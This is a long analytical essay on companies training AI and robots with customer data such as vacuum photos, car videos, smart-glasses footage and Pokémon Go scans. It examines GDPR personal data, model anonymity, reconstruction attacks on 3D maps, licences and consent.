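In October 2024 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that Ecovacs was using photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI. The data came from a "product improvement program" that customers could join in the app. The ABC said the app did not tell them what data the company would collect. Ecovacs replied that its users were taking part willingly.

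*Ecovacs Accused of Privacy Violations with AI-Enabled Vacuums* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the case as an actual harm, though its summary includes the word "allegedly". An AI system generated the entry from news coverage, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

The argument is mostly about what customers agreed to. In *When T8 AIVI is patrolling at home, where are the photos captured* (2020), Ecovacs promised owners of one vacuum model that it would not access or process photos from home patrols "without your agreement". Signing up for a product improvement programme could count as agreement, in which case Ecovacs would have kept its promise even to customers who did not know what they were agreeing to. A later section discusses whether such agreement counts as legal consent.

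Ecovacs could sell a working vacuum without collecting customers' pictures, because the pictures a vacuum uses to navigate can stay on the machine. Some manufacturers told CHOICE that their vacuums delete each picture as soon as they identify the object in it. Roborock and Arlec said that they leave customers' maps on the robot. Manufacturers that collect the pictures do so to improve later versions, which may well benefit their customers.

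### iRobot's new owner

A company's promises about data also depend on who owns it. According to Fortune (2025), iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, after its value had fallen from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million. Picea, the Chinese firm that had lent iRobot money and manufactured most of its vacuums, took over all of iRobot's shares in January 2026.

In 2022, Angle promised that iRobot "does not – and will not – sell customers' personal information" (Demaitre, 2026, *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*). Picea's takeover did not literally break that promise, because Picea bought the company and the company still holds the data. Niantic instead sold its games to Scopely in 2025 while the scans stayed with Niantic Spatial, and neither its players nor iRobot's customers had a say in the deals.

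Some of iRobot's founders had worried about Chinese ownership of a company with robots in so many American homes. In response to such concerns, iRobot set up a subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect American customers' data (iRobot, 2026). It has an independent board of US citizens and its own data security officer. iRobot Safe still belongs to iRobot, which Picea owns, so its independence depends on its board and its rules. Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) describes it as a US-controlled spin-off, which makes it sound more separate than it is.

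iRobot says that these and other controls also protect customers outside the United States, but it made the new subsidiary responsible only for American data. Its announcement is also about access to data, and leaves open what Picea may do with models that iRobot has already trained. Picea has made more than 20 million robot vacuums, many of them for other brands. If it were to put iRobot's object recognition into those machines, customers' pictures could stay safely in the United States while competitors' vacuums benefited from them. There is no evidence that Picea has done this. It is simply a use that rules about access to data would not prevent.

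For *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar*, Babiloni (2026) asked the main vacuum brands in November 2026 what they do with customers' data, and at first only iRobot and Roborock answered. iRobot said that it uses the data to clean the home effectively and show customers the results, and that it would never sell or misuse it. Angle was more open about product development in 2022, when he said that iRobot also used customers' information to improve the robots' performance. Babiloni notes that manufacturers could also use maps of people's homes for targeted advertising, but does not claim that iRobot does so.

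### Cars and dashcams

Tesla trains its driver-assistance software on video from its customers' cars. Owners can agree to share recordings, and Tesla's employees label the pedestrians, road signs and other objects in them. The company told customers in its privacy notice that the recordings "remain anonymous and are not linked to you or your vehicle".

In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described videos of crashes and one of a naked man approaching a car. Seven of them said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the owner lived. Reuters did not obtain any of the shared recordings, so its account depends on the testimony of several former employees. Their story closely resembles the one about iRobot, since in both cases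 some of the people labeling pictures for a company shared them for other reasons.

The car's owner gets better driver assistance from the training, but the naked man probably didn't own the car, and neither do most of the pedestrians and cyclists a Tesla films on an ordinary drive. These bystanders far outnumber the owners.

Dashcam companies can sell recordings to developers the driver has no relationship with. Nexar sells dashcams to drivers who want evidence in case of an accident, and markets driving data to developers of self-driving systems. Its own researchers have trained a model called BADAS on dashcam videos to predict collisions. For Nexar's customers, training is a secondary use of the videos. Hivemapper's videos may look much the same, but it recruits drivers specifically to make a map and pays them in cryptocurrency.

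### Camera glasses

Camera glasses record what the wearer sees, often including the wearer's hands, which is the kind of footage developers of household robots want. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers at a contractor in Kenya had reviewed footage from Meta's glasses to label data for the company's AI. The workers said they had seen people undressing and using the bathroom. The reports do not establish that anyone trained a robot on the footage.

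Ma and colleagues' experiment showed that first-person video can help train robots, and researchers at Georgia Tech have trained a robot with recordings of people's hands from Aria, a pair of research glasses made by Meta. The Georgia Tech team made the recordings specifically to train the robot. Like the video from paid contractors' head-mounted cameras, these recordings show that footage from ordinary customers would be useful, but they are not evidence that Meta or anyone else has trained robots with such footage.

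### Close purposes and intimate data

When iRobot trains a vacuum on pictures from a vacuum, the new use is very close to the original one, because the training produces what the owner wants, a machine that avoids cables. But the pictures come from inside a home, so they can reveal private details. A scan of a statue reveals almost nothing about the player who made it, though that player may never have thought it would be used to guide a delivery robot or perhaps a soldier.

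These cases don't belong on a single scale, because the people affected have different complaints. The woman in the bathroom was harmed when strangers saw her picture, and the harm would have been the same if iRobot had been training a surgical robot. Better security would have helped her, and so would blurring people before the labellers saw the images. Neither would help a player who objects to military use of the map, because that objection doesn't depend on anyone looking at the scan. The only remedy for that complaint is to tell players about the purpose in advance and let them refuse.

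How close a new use seems to the original purpose also depends on how broadly that purpose is described. Niantic's founder, Hanke, treats Pikachu and the delivery robot as one problem, and he has a point about the engineering, but a player who enjoys Pikachu may have no interest in delivery robots. If a company may describe its purpose as "navigation" or "improving our products", almost any use will seem close to the original one.

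Using gameplay clips to train robots is even further from users' original purpose than using the scans. Players who scanned a statue knew they were helping to map real places, while someone who uploads a clip to Medal usually wants to show friends a good shot. However, most clips reveal less about a person than any camera pointed at the real world.

The type of product doesn't determine how intimate a recording is, either. A vacuum's picture of a chair leg is harmless, while De Hingh, the Dutch player who scanned the inside of his apartment for Pokémon Go, gave Niantic a recording much more private than a scan of a statue. If that scan was used for training, an intimate recording served a purpose far from the one he had in mind.

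## Is a scan personal data, and does the trained model still contain it?

The GDPR applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU, but it covers only personal data. If a scan contained nothing about an identifiable person, Niantic Spatial would need no legal basis under the GDPR to train on it. Players couldn't use the GDPR to have the scan deleted, and its rules about the purposes data can be used for wouldn't apply.

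A company can train a model on personal data without the model containing any. The GDPR then governs the training but not the model.

### When is a person identifiable?

Information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain both conditions. The guidelines are a draft, with comments open until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), so the details may change.

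Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A video of someone relates to them through its content. A house's value relates to its owner when a tax office uses it to calculate their taxes. A taxi's location relates to the driver if it shows when the driver takes a break, even if the company uses it only to plan better routes.

Someone can be identified without a name if they can be told apart from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, several people on a street are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so that combination identifies that person.

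Data can be personal even if the organisation holding it needs outside help to identify the person. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in 2016, in a case that Patrick Breyer brought against Germany because federal websites had stored his dynamic IP address, which changed from one connection to the next. The websites couldn't tell whose address it was, but his internet provider could. The Court decided that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help, according to European Sources Online's *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). A method of identification doesn't count if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

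In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court considered the same problem from the perspective of a company that receives data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with codes that only the SRB could link back to them (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*) and passed comments on to the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

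The Court ruled in September 2025 that coded data is not automatically personal data "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. Whether it counts as personal data depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the people. But the SRB still lost on the duty to inform. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court judged this duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and the SRB knew then who had written them.

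The same scan can therefore be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. Niantic released some of its scans to academic researchers, who may have had no way to find out who made them, even if Niantic could.

This test looks fairly stable. The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR (covered in a later section), but White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

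### One scan of a fountain

Suppose a player films a fountain in a town square. The upload contains the video, the time and place, and the phone's movements, and we need to ask separately whether each of these is personal data.

The account identifier is the easiest case because it singles out one player, even if the player registered under a false name. Niantic also needed to know, at least briefly, who had uploaded a scan, because it gave that player a reward. The scan was therefore personal data when Niantic collected it, whatever the company did with the identifier afterwards.

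The time and place don't identify anyone on their own, since dozens of people may have been at the fountain. But a location-based game also has records of where its players are. Anyone with both the scan and those records could look up which account was at the fountain at 14:32, so deleting the account number from the scan doesn't make it anonymous for a company that keeps such records.

Since the sale of the games, Niantic Spatial has had the scans, while Scopely presumably holds the account records. This resembles Breyer's case, with Scopely as the internet provider. If Niantic Spatial has a lawful and practical way to obtain the records, the scans may still be personal data in its hands. A contract forbidding this would help show that they are not, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban like a legal one, because companies can change or ignore their contracts.

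One scan covers only a few steps around an object such as a fountain, so it reveals little of a player's route, but a series of scans by the same player can reveal more. The EDPB describes an app whose operator deletes all names but keeps each user's movements over 24 hours. Those movements reveal the user's home and workplace because they show where the user spends every night and every working day. Keen players made hundreds of scans, presumably often near home. A similar analysis might work on these scans if Niantic replaced account names with codes but kept the same code for all of a player's scans. The analysis would be much harder if Niantic also removed the link between the scans.

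Faces in a scan are personal data if someone could realistically identify the people, even if Niantic doesn't know who they are. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) raises concerns about cameras that look like ordinary eyewear and record people without their knowledge. A player filming a fountain with a raised phone is easier to notice, but bystanders can't tell that the video is going to a mapping company. The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, which may cover the player but not the company that receives the video.

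Number plates relate to cars, and through them to their owners. Niantic can't usually look up an owner, but the police can, and a neighbour may know whose car it is. Whether the plate is personal data for Niantic depends on whether the company could identify the owner, or is likely to pass the footage to someone who could.

A scan of a home's interior is much more clearly personal data. De Hingh, the Dutch player who scanned his apartment, may not have appeared in the video, but his belongings reveal things about him, and the GPS reading gives his approximate address. A scan that showed medication or a religious object might also fall under the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data. The Court has held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under those rules, as the EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion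 on AI models.

Measurements of the fountain are not personal data, because they contain no information about anyone, and it is hard to think of a realistic use that would change this. Critics who treat every part of Niantic's map as personal data therefore go too far. But Niantic received the measurements with the rest of the scan, and if a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and the company doesn't handle them separately, the EDPB would treat all of it as containing personal data.

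### What blurring and unlinking achieve

Niantic promised in 2020 to blur faces and number plates automatically and not to tie videos to accounts. A labeller learns much less about a stranger whose face is blurred, and without account links, someone who steals the videos can't simply sort them by player.

Blurring a person's face leaves their clothes, dog, companions and location visible. A friend might still recognise them, and so might software that compares the video with other footage from the same afternoon. A car with a blurred plate might be identified by its unusual colour and the house it is parked outside. Blurring faces would hide almost nothing personal in De Hingh's apartment.

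At Niantic's scale, even a small error rate in the blurring software matters. As a hypothetical example, if one in ten of its 30 billion images contained a face and the software missed one face in a thousand, three million faces would remain visible. The legal standard allows some risk, but the risk must be insignificant for every person in the dataset, so a low average risk isn't enough.

These measures also don't cancel the company's earlier duties. A company that receives an image of a face and then blurs it has already processed personal data, and the blurring itself needs a legal basis. Under the SRB ruling, a company also can't withhold who will receive the data on the grounds that the recipient won't be able to identify anyone. The EDPB adds that companies shouldn't call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

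Unlinking better protects players from snooping, but it can also take away some of their control. If Niantic Spatial really can't tell which scans a player made, it can't easily find them when that player asks to have them deleted.

### Rebuilding pictures from a map

Niantic Spatial denies that its models copy the scans or give access to them. The first denial is easy to believe, because a model's weights don't look like a video. Whether someone can recover images from a model is a separate technical question, which researchers have studied most closely for conventional maps.

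Each point in such a map usually has a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what the image looked like around that point. The software uses the descriptor to recognise the point in a new picture. Companies often deleted the original photographs after building the map and regarded this as a privacy measure.

Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions*, showed that this wasn't enough. They projected the points onto a flat image from a chosen viewpoint and used three neural networks to fill in the rest of the image. VisibNet identifies which points should be hidden behind something else, since a sparse cloud has no solid surfaces to block them from view. CoarseNet turns the visible points into a rough colour picture, and RefineNet adds detail.

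The researchers used about 150,000 internet photographs of 196 landmarks and about 400,000 images of 464 indoor scenes. They tested the networks on 139 places not in the training data, so the networks couldn't have memorized the answers. The table shows how similar CoarseNet's pictures, before RefineNet improved them, were to the originals. Identical pictures would score 1.

| What the map keeps for each point | Landmarks | Indoor scenes |
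|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| Position and colour | 0.403 | 0.546 |
| Position and descriptor | 0.438 | 0.539 |
| Position, colour and descriptor | 0.448 | 0.594 |

Removing the colours from a company's map would help little, and RefineNet can generate plausible ones anyway. Removing the descriptors as well would help much more, but this kind of positioning software needs them to match a new photograph to the map. Thinning out the map doesn't solve the problem either. With a fifth of the points, the score for indoor scenes fell from 0.594 to 0.542.

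The scores don't measure whether a person would recognise the place. Pittaluga and colleagues rely on examples for that, including recognisable bathrooms, classrooms and bedrooms. They also show failures. Straight lines came out bent, a dark line appeared on a wall that didn't have one, and the base of a statue vanished because the building behind it had many more points.

People who were walking past don't reappear in the pictures. The mapping software looks for features that stay in the same place, so moving objects drop out of the map. Niantic's requirement that scans of a place span at least five hours should also remove many parked cars. The attack is therefore a much greater privacy threat to someone whose living room was scanned than to people who walked past a scanned fountain.

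An attacker also needs the map. A robot that sends a picture to Niantic Spatial and gets back a position doesn't have the map, but a device that had to work offline would need to store it. So deleting the original scans doesn't guarantee that the map is anonymous, especially if the company gives it to customers.

### The line cloud and how it failed

In the same year, Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues proposed a defence in *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization*. They replaced every point in the map with a line through it in a random direction, then discarded the point. The original point could be anywhere along the line, so an attacker has no points to project onto a picture.

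A device can still find its position, but it needs more matches between its picture and the map. Its pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Matching a spot in the picture to a known point gives two equations, so three matches are enough in principle. If the map has a line in place of each point, a match shows only that the device's line of sight crosses that line somewhere. This gives one equation, so the device needs six matches.

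*How Privacy-Preserving are Line Clouds?* (Chelani, Kahl and Sattler, 2021) showed that an attacker can estimate the original points from the lines. The lines have random directions, but the points they run through cluster on walls and furniture. If two points were close together, their lines also pass close to each other near those points. The attacker can therefore estimate where a line's original point was from the places where neighbouring lines come closest to it. The estimates were accurate enough to recover approximate image content by the earlier method.

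These studies show that a map that looks meaningless to a person can still contain enough information to reconstruct a picture. They are several years old and concern conventional maps, so they don't measure what an attacker could do to Niantic Spatial's system today. The tools have become cheaper since then. In 2026 the EDPB wrote that most documented techniques for identifying people already run on ordinary hardware, and that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost further.

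### One place or many

Niantic's small neural networks don't contain a list of points and descriptors, so Pittaluga's method doesn't directly apply to them. Their size also limits what they can hold. A network with three million weights takes up about six megabytes at two bytes per weight. If it learned from ten scans with 200 images each, that leaves three kilobytes per image, which is far too little for a detailed photograph, so in this sense the network is not a copy.

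But the network is trained specifically to memorize one place. Someone who had it could test whether it covers a particular place by feeding in a photograph and checking whether the predicted positions fit together. Finding out what an unknown room looks like would be harder, because the attacker would have to search for a picture that the network recognizes as a view of the room. This is called model inversion, and it is among the attacks that the EDPB expects developers to test against.

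A general model trained on many places is different, because its developers want it to learn what places have in common. The EDPB suggests a way to check whether a conclusion about a person really comes from that person's data. In simplified form, it asks whether:

*P*( *S* | *A*(*D*), *z* ) ≈ *P*( *S* | *A*(*D*′), *z* )

*D* is all the training data, and *D*′ is the same data without one person's records. *A* is the process that turns the data into a model, *z* is anything else the attacker knows, and *S* is a statement about the person, such as "there is a piano in De Hingh's living room". If the attacker can guess *S* equally well with the model trained on *D* or the one trained on *D*′, the guess comes from general knowledge about Dutch living rooms. If the guess is much better with the model trained on De Hingh's scan, that model reveals something about him.

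A network fitted only to De Hingh's apartment would fail this test, since it wouldn't exist without his scans. Niantic probably never made one, because the company needed at least ten usable scans of a place to build a map. A general model has no such minimum and could in principle learn from a single visit. His scan would be a tiny part of its training data, so it would probably have little effect on the model, but models sometimes memorise unusual examples.

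The privacy risk also depends on what the model produces. A model that returns only a position and a direction can't show anyone a living room in normal use. A large geospatial model that predicts what a camera would see from an unfilmed angle might show one by accident. The risk may therefore grow as Niantic Spatial gets closer to the model it announced in 2024.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

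Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board in 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board said no, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data directly from the weights or obtain it through a query, intentionally or not. An authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, as well as the possibility of leaks. It may therefore demand more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use.

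The board says a company could offer evidence that it left out unnecessary personal data, used training methods that discourage memorisation, and tested the model against known attacks. One such training method is differential privacy, which adds measured noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. The ratio of weights to training data also matters, because a large model trained on little data can memorise more of it. None of this evidence is conclusive, and a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

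This demanding standard puts the burden of proof on the company. "A mere assertion of anonymity" is not enough, and if an authority can't confirm the claim from the company's documents, it may find that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Niantic Spatial's statement about its models may well be true, but a European authority would want to see the tests behind it.

The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so the company could also argue that its training data was already anonymous. Blurring and unlinking would then have to be enough on their own to make the data anonymous, which is doubtful for home interiors. The argument would be quite strong for a model trained only on well-cleaned pictures of fountains.

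### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB also considers three hypothetical scenarios in which a company trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Niantic's training was unlawful.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, and the model it uses still contains personal data, authorities have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects the later use. An order to delete the data would normally prevent the company from using it further. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training also counts against the company.

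If another company deploys a model that still contains personal data, it has to check how the model was trained, including where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if the deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the board doesn't accept this declaration as conclusive proof.

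Coco's robots work in Helsinki, so this could matter in practice. If Coco ran a copy of a model that contained personal data, it would probably need to do such a check. If it only sends pictures to Niantic Spatial and receives positions, it's less clear that Coco processes any personal data left in the weights. The two companies would first have to establish which decisions about the processing each of them makes.

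If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful. But the EDPB (2025) stresses in a presentation that the standard for anonymity is high. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data, such as footage of pedestrians that a robot records while using the model.

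Under the opinion, authorities can still punish a company for training a model unlawfully, even if the company later makes the model anonymous. They can impose a fine or order the company to erase the dataset, and in serious cases the model, if that is proportionate. A later section covers cases in which regulators have ordered companies to delete models. These powers partly answer the objection that it is unfair for a company to keep a useful product after breaking the law to train it. But once a model is anonymous, data protection law gives little help to a player who only dislikes how robots or soldiers use it.

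### Data about nobody

Some of the data used to train robots isn't personal, such as readings of how a vacuum's wheels slip on carpet, if nobody can trace them to a household. The GDPR doesn't cover these readings, but the EU's Data Act may. It has applied since September 2025 and gives people rights over the data their connected products generate.

A connected product is one that collects data about its use or surroundings and can pass it on, as robot vacuums and modern cars do. Article 4(13) allows the data holder, usually the manufacturer, to use readily available non-personal data from a connected product only under a contract with the user. A vacuum maker that wants to train on non-personal wheel readings therefore needs a contract that allows it.

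Oddly, then, a company can sometimes use personal data without anyone's agreement, by relying on legitimate interest, but needs an agreement to use non-personal data. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the manufacturer can include the contract in the terms that owners accept when they set up the machine. Article 4(13) also forbids manufacturers to use the data to gain insights that could undermine the user's commercial position, but this protects businesses, such as taxi companies, more than households that own a vacuum.

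The rule covers only data that the manufacturer designed the product to make available, so pictures that never leave the vacuum may fall outside it. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, also exclude content that users record and information that a company derives from the data through substantial further investment. This derived information probably includes a trained model. A dashcam is harder to classify than a car's built-in sensors because people buy it specifically to record video.

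Article 4(13) probably doesn't apply to Pokémon Go scans. A phone is a connected product too, but the game is only software that runs on it. The Data Act also covers "related services", meaning software that a product needs for one of its functions, or that someone later connects to it to add or change functions. A player could argue that the game adds an augmented-reality function, but the phone's camera and GPS work just as well without it. A scan is also a video that the player chooses to record, so it looks more like excluded content than sensor data. For a picture that shows only a fountain, Niantic Spatial's rights therefore depend mostly on the terms that players accepted.

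## Did people agree by accepting the terms?

Players who scanned a fountain certainly agreed to something, but "agreed" can mean that they granted a copyright licence, accepted a contract or gave consent under data protection law, and they can do one of these without the others. Hackaday's *Pokemon Go Had Players Capturing More Than They Realized* (2026) takes the simplest view, that Niantic can build a business on the scans because "that's precisely what players agreed to when they installed the game".

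A copyright licence is permission to copy and use a work. Someone who films a fountain usually owns the rights in the video, so Niantic needs a licence even if nobody appears in it. A contract consists of mutual promises, which players accept by using the game. Consent in data protection law is permission to use personal data for a stated purpose, and the GDPR requires much more for it than a ticked box under the terms of service. A company can therefore have a valid licence to a video but no right to process the personal data in it.

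### The licence to the videos

Niantic took broad licences from its players long before it asked them for scans. A 2017 article published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, discussed who owned the data that players had submitted to Ingress. It quoted a clause that gave Niantic a transferable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to their content.

Pokémon Go had similar terms. Prima Games' *Pokemon GO Update* reprints the version of 9 May, probably from 2023. Players kept ownership of their content but gave Niantic a perpetual licence, which the company could transfer or sublicense. The licence let the company make "any new product or service" from the content.

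The licence included a right to make new products, and a positioning system for robots looks like one, so the licence probably covers it. A player could object that the licence applied only "in connection with operating and providing the Services", and only to content provided "to be made available through Services". The second phrase describes a photo shared with other players better than a video sent to Niantic's servers for processing. However, Niantic defined its services to include all its products, and a court might well treat the right to make new ones as decisive.

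In May 2025, Niantic (2025) removed most of this doubt with new terms. These put scans in their own category, "AR Content", and extended the licence to the products and technologies of any company that receives scans from Niantic. Hackaday applies this clause to scans that players had made years before, but the clause was missing from the earlier terms that Prima Games reprinted. Hackaday may still be right about the licence, because the old one was so broad.

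The older licence for Pokémon Go scans didn't mention AI training. Diffchecker's *Niantic to Niantic Spatial ToS changes*, a user's side-by-side comparison of two sets of terms, shows that Niantic Spatial added "the training of machine learning and AI models" to its own licence on 30 May 2025. The older licence may still have allowed training, since lawyers often spell out what they think a company may already do, but players couldn't have learned about the training by reading that licence.

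Players accepted the terms by using the game. Niantic could change the terms by posting a new version, which bound anyone who kept playing. In the EU, unfair terms in consumer contracts don't bind the consumer, so a court there could refuse to apply a badly one-sided clause.

### What the privacy policies named

Niantic set out its purposes and legal bases in its privacy policy. Diffchecker's *Niantic Privacy Policy changes 21/06/2021* contains the July 2020 and June 2021 versions, and Niantic's *Privacy Policy* (2023) has the same wording on scans. When the company split, Niantic (2025) and Niantic Spatial (2025) issued separate policies on the same day. Niantic Spatial (2026) published another in February 2026, and Scopely Explore (2026), as the games company is now called, published its own in July.

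| Policy | Stated use of scans | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Niantic, 2020, 2021 and 2023 | A "3D understanding of real-world places", to offer users new AR experiences | Consent |
| Niantic, May 2025 | A third party's 3D understanding of places "and related technologies and services" | Consent |
| Niantic Spatial, May 2025 | New AR experiences; also AI training, after anonymising the scans | Consent for the filming, legitimate interest for the training |
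| Niantic Spatial, February 2026 | No clause on scans; personal data in general may train "geospatial models" and other AI | Legitimate interest |
| Scopely Explore, July 2026 | The clause on scan videos is gone | None given |

The licence was much broader than Niantic's public announcements, but the privacy policy was about as narrow as they were. Niantic Spatial's May 2025 policy is the earliest of these policies to mention AI training. By then, players had been scanning for almost five years, and six months had passed since Niantic announced its large geospatial model.

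Niantic Spatial can't easily apply the newer wording to older scans. Niantic wrote in 2023 that personal data is "covered by the Privacy Policy in effect at the time" of collection. Niantic Spatial defended itself on the same grounds, telling Kotaku that the scans were subject to the terms and policy of the time. But by that principle, a scan from 2021 is covered by a policy in which the stated goal is AR experiences.

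Niantic was more open about a possible sale. Its policies described users' information as "a business asset" that would pass to a buyer along with the company or its assets. Players who read this could tell that a buyer would get their data, but not what the buyer might do with it.

Niantic's statements about whether scans contain personal data are hard to reconcile. In May 2020, Niantic told Pokémon GO players that it "does not collect or store any personal data" in connection with the videos. Two months later, its policy listed the videos among the personal data it would use only with consent. In its 2025 policy, Niantic called the uploads pseudonymised, meaning the recipient couldn't directly identify a player without further identifiers, which Niantic kept. Such uploads, like the SRB's coded comments, are not necessarily anonymous.

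### Was it consent?

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a company must be able to prove that it has consent, must keep the request clearly separate from other matters, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Niantic chose consent as its legal basis for scans, so these conditions applied wherever a scan contained personal data.

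The scans easily meet the requirement that consent be unambiguous. Niantic's *Scanning a PokéStop* describes a prompt that players had to accept before their first scan. They then had to record and upload each video. This is the companies' best reply to the critics, and a good one. BGR's *Your Pokémon Go Camera Data Was Actually Used*, though otherwise critical, also concludes that players gave the data voluntarily, because Niantic had asked for additional agreement to record. The argument applies only to the scanning prompt. Installing a game and accepting its general terms would not count as consent to scanning, because consent that is a non-negotiable part of the terms is presumed not to be freely given.

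Rewards don't make consent invalid under the GDPR, but the company has to show that people could refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB (2024) considered the harder case of platforms that charge users who refuse behavioural advertising, and concluded that the fee must not be so high that it effectively prevents a free choice. A Pokémon Go player who refused to scan paid nothing and missed only some extra items, such as Poffins, which Pokémon GO Hub considered a worthwhile reward. One Hackaday commenter said they had played for ten years without starting the original scanning task.

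Players may have felt more pressure to scan after 2021, when Pokémon GO began giving everyone better rewards at PokéStops with more scans. A local group could then pressure a member who didn't want to scan. But players who refused also got the better rewards once others had scanned the PokéStop. It is hard to argue that the rewards kept adults from consenting freely.

The specificity requirement is a much bigger problem for Niantic Spatial. Training a geospatial model arguably fits the "3D understanding of real-world places" that Niantic described. But the stated goal was new AR experiences for "our users", and food delivery by robot is not an AR experience. Helping soldiers find their position is even further from what players accepted.

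To get valid consent to use players' data for delivery robots, Niantic would have had to mention robots, or at least navigation for other companies' machines. Asking for consent to "improve our services" would probably have been too broad. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague.

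The same objection applies to Ecovacs, which collected pictures through a "product improvement program". If the ABC was right that the app didn't tell customers what data the company would collect, those who willingly joined didn't give informed agreement either.

Players who scanned locations were better informed, since Niantic had told them about the map. But even people who followed the game closely didn't foresee the later uses. When Niantic added the scanning tasks in 2020, Mein-MMO wrote that the developers wanted to make a digital record of the whole world, and guessed that players might soon see videos at PokéStops.

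The 2025 policy also told players that their scans went directly to a "Third-Party Service", presumably Niantic Spatial, but didn't name the company in that clause. If another company wants to rely on consent that Niantic collected, players should know which company it is. The prompt in the app may have named it, in which case this objection doesn't apply.

### What withdrawal can still achieve

Niantic let players change their minds by switching off the scanning feature, but under its 2025 policy this applied only "on a going-forward basis". Hackaday concludes that players can stop future uploads but can't remove old ones, because Niantic treats uploaded scans as anonymous. But Niantic also offered players a general right to have their personal data deleted, so whether they can have old scans removed depends on whether the scans really are anonymous.

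Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A company must then stop processing that depends on the consent, and delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. If a player withdrew consent for a scan that Niantic Spatial could still identify, the company could delete the video and build the next map of that place without it, which would remove the scan's influence from the map.

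Withdrawal has much less effect on a general model that the company has already trained, because the surest way to remove a video's influence is to train the model again without it. A company is unlikely to do that every time one player withdraws, but it could leave withdrawn scans out of the next full training run.

Players who scanned under the earlier policies therefore probably gave valid consent for their scans to be used for AR mapping, but not for delivery robots or military positioning. Niantic Spatial's newer policies rely on legitimate interest for AI training. A company can't simply switch to that basis afterwards to justify processing that relied on flawed consent. A later section considers when legitimate interest can justify training.

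### Does anyone read the terms?

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a study by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, tested whether people read terms before accepting them. The researchers asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could read its privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" button, and 74% skipped it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although reading it at normal speed would have taken about half an hour. All the students saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, although they should have taken at least 15 minutes to read.

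The researchers had planted clauses in the terms under which NameDrop would share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and users would give up their first-born child as payment for the service. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms.

The participants were all students, and they had little to lose by joining a new social network. But people who install a free game are probably not much more careful. Pokémon Go's terms ran to nearly 9,000 words in the version that Prima Games reprinted, which would take more than half an hour to read at the speed the researchers assumed. Prima Games called them a document that nobody was expected to read. Fans discussing that update argued about a ban on multiple accounts and whether they could still make memes without the game's trademark, but they gave much less attention to the licence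 to their content.

Niantic Spatial's policy of February 2026 still contains a drafting note, "Niantic Spatial to insert examples", where it should describe the data the company gets from other developers' apps.

The NameDrop experiment is strong evidence against treating acceptance of long terms as informed agreement. It is weaker evidence about a short prompt that appears just before someone films a statue, because people are more likely to read a prompt like that. Reading more wouldn't have helped Pokémon Go players much, because the 2021 privacy policy didn't mention robots.

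In 2025 the privacy group noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted the company to train AI on their personal data. Noyb was campaigning against Meta's plans, and people may answer a survey differently from how they choose in an app. Still, the result suggests that companies shouldn't assume users want their data used this way just because they haven't objected.

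### People who agreed to nothing

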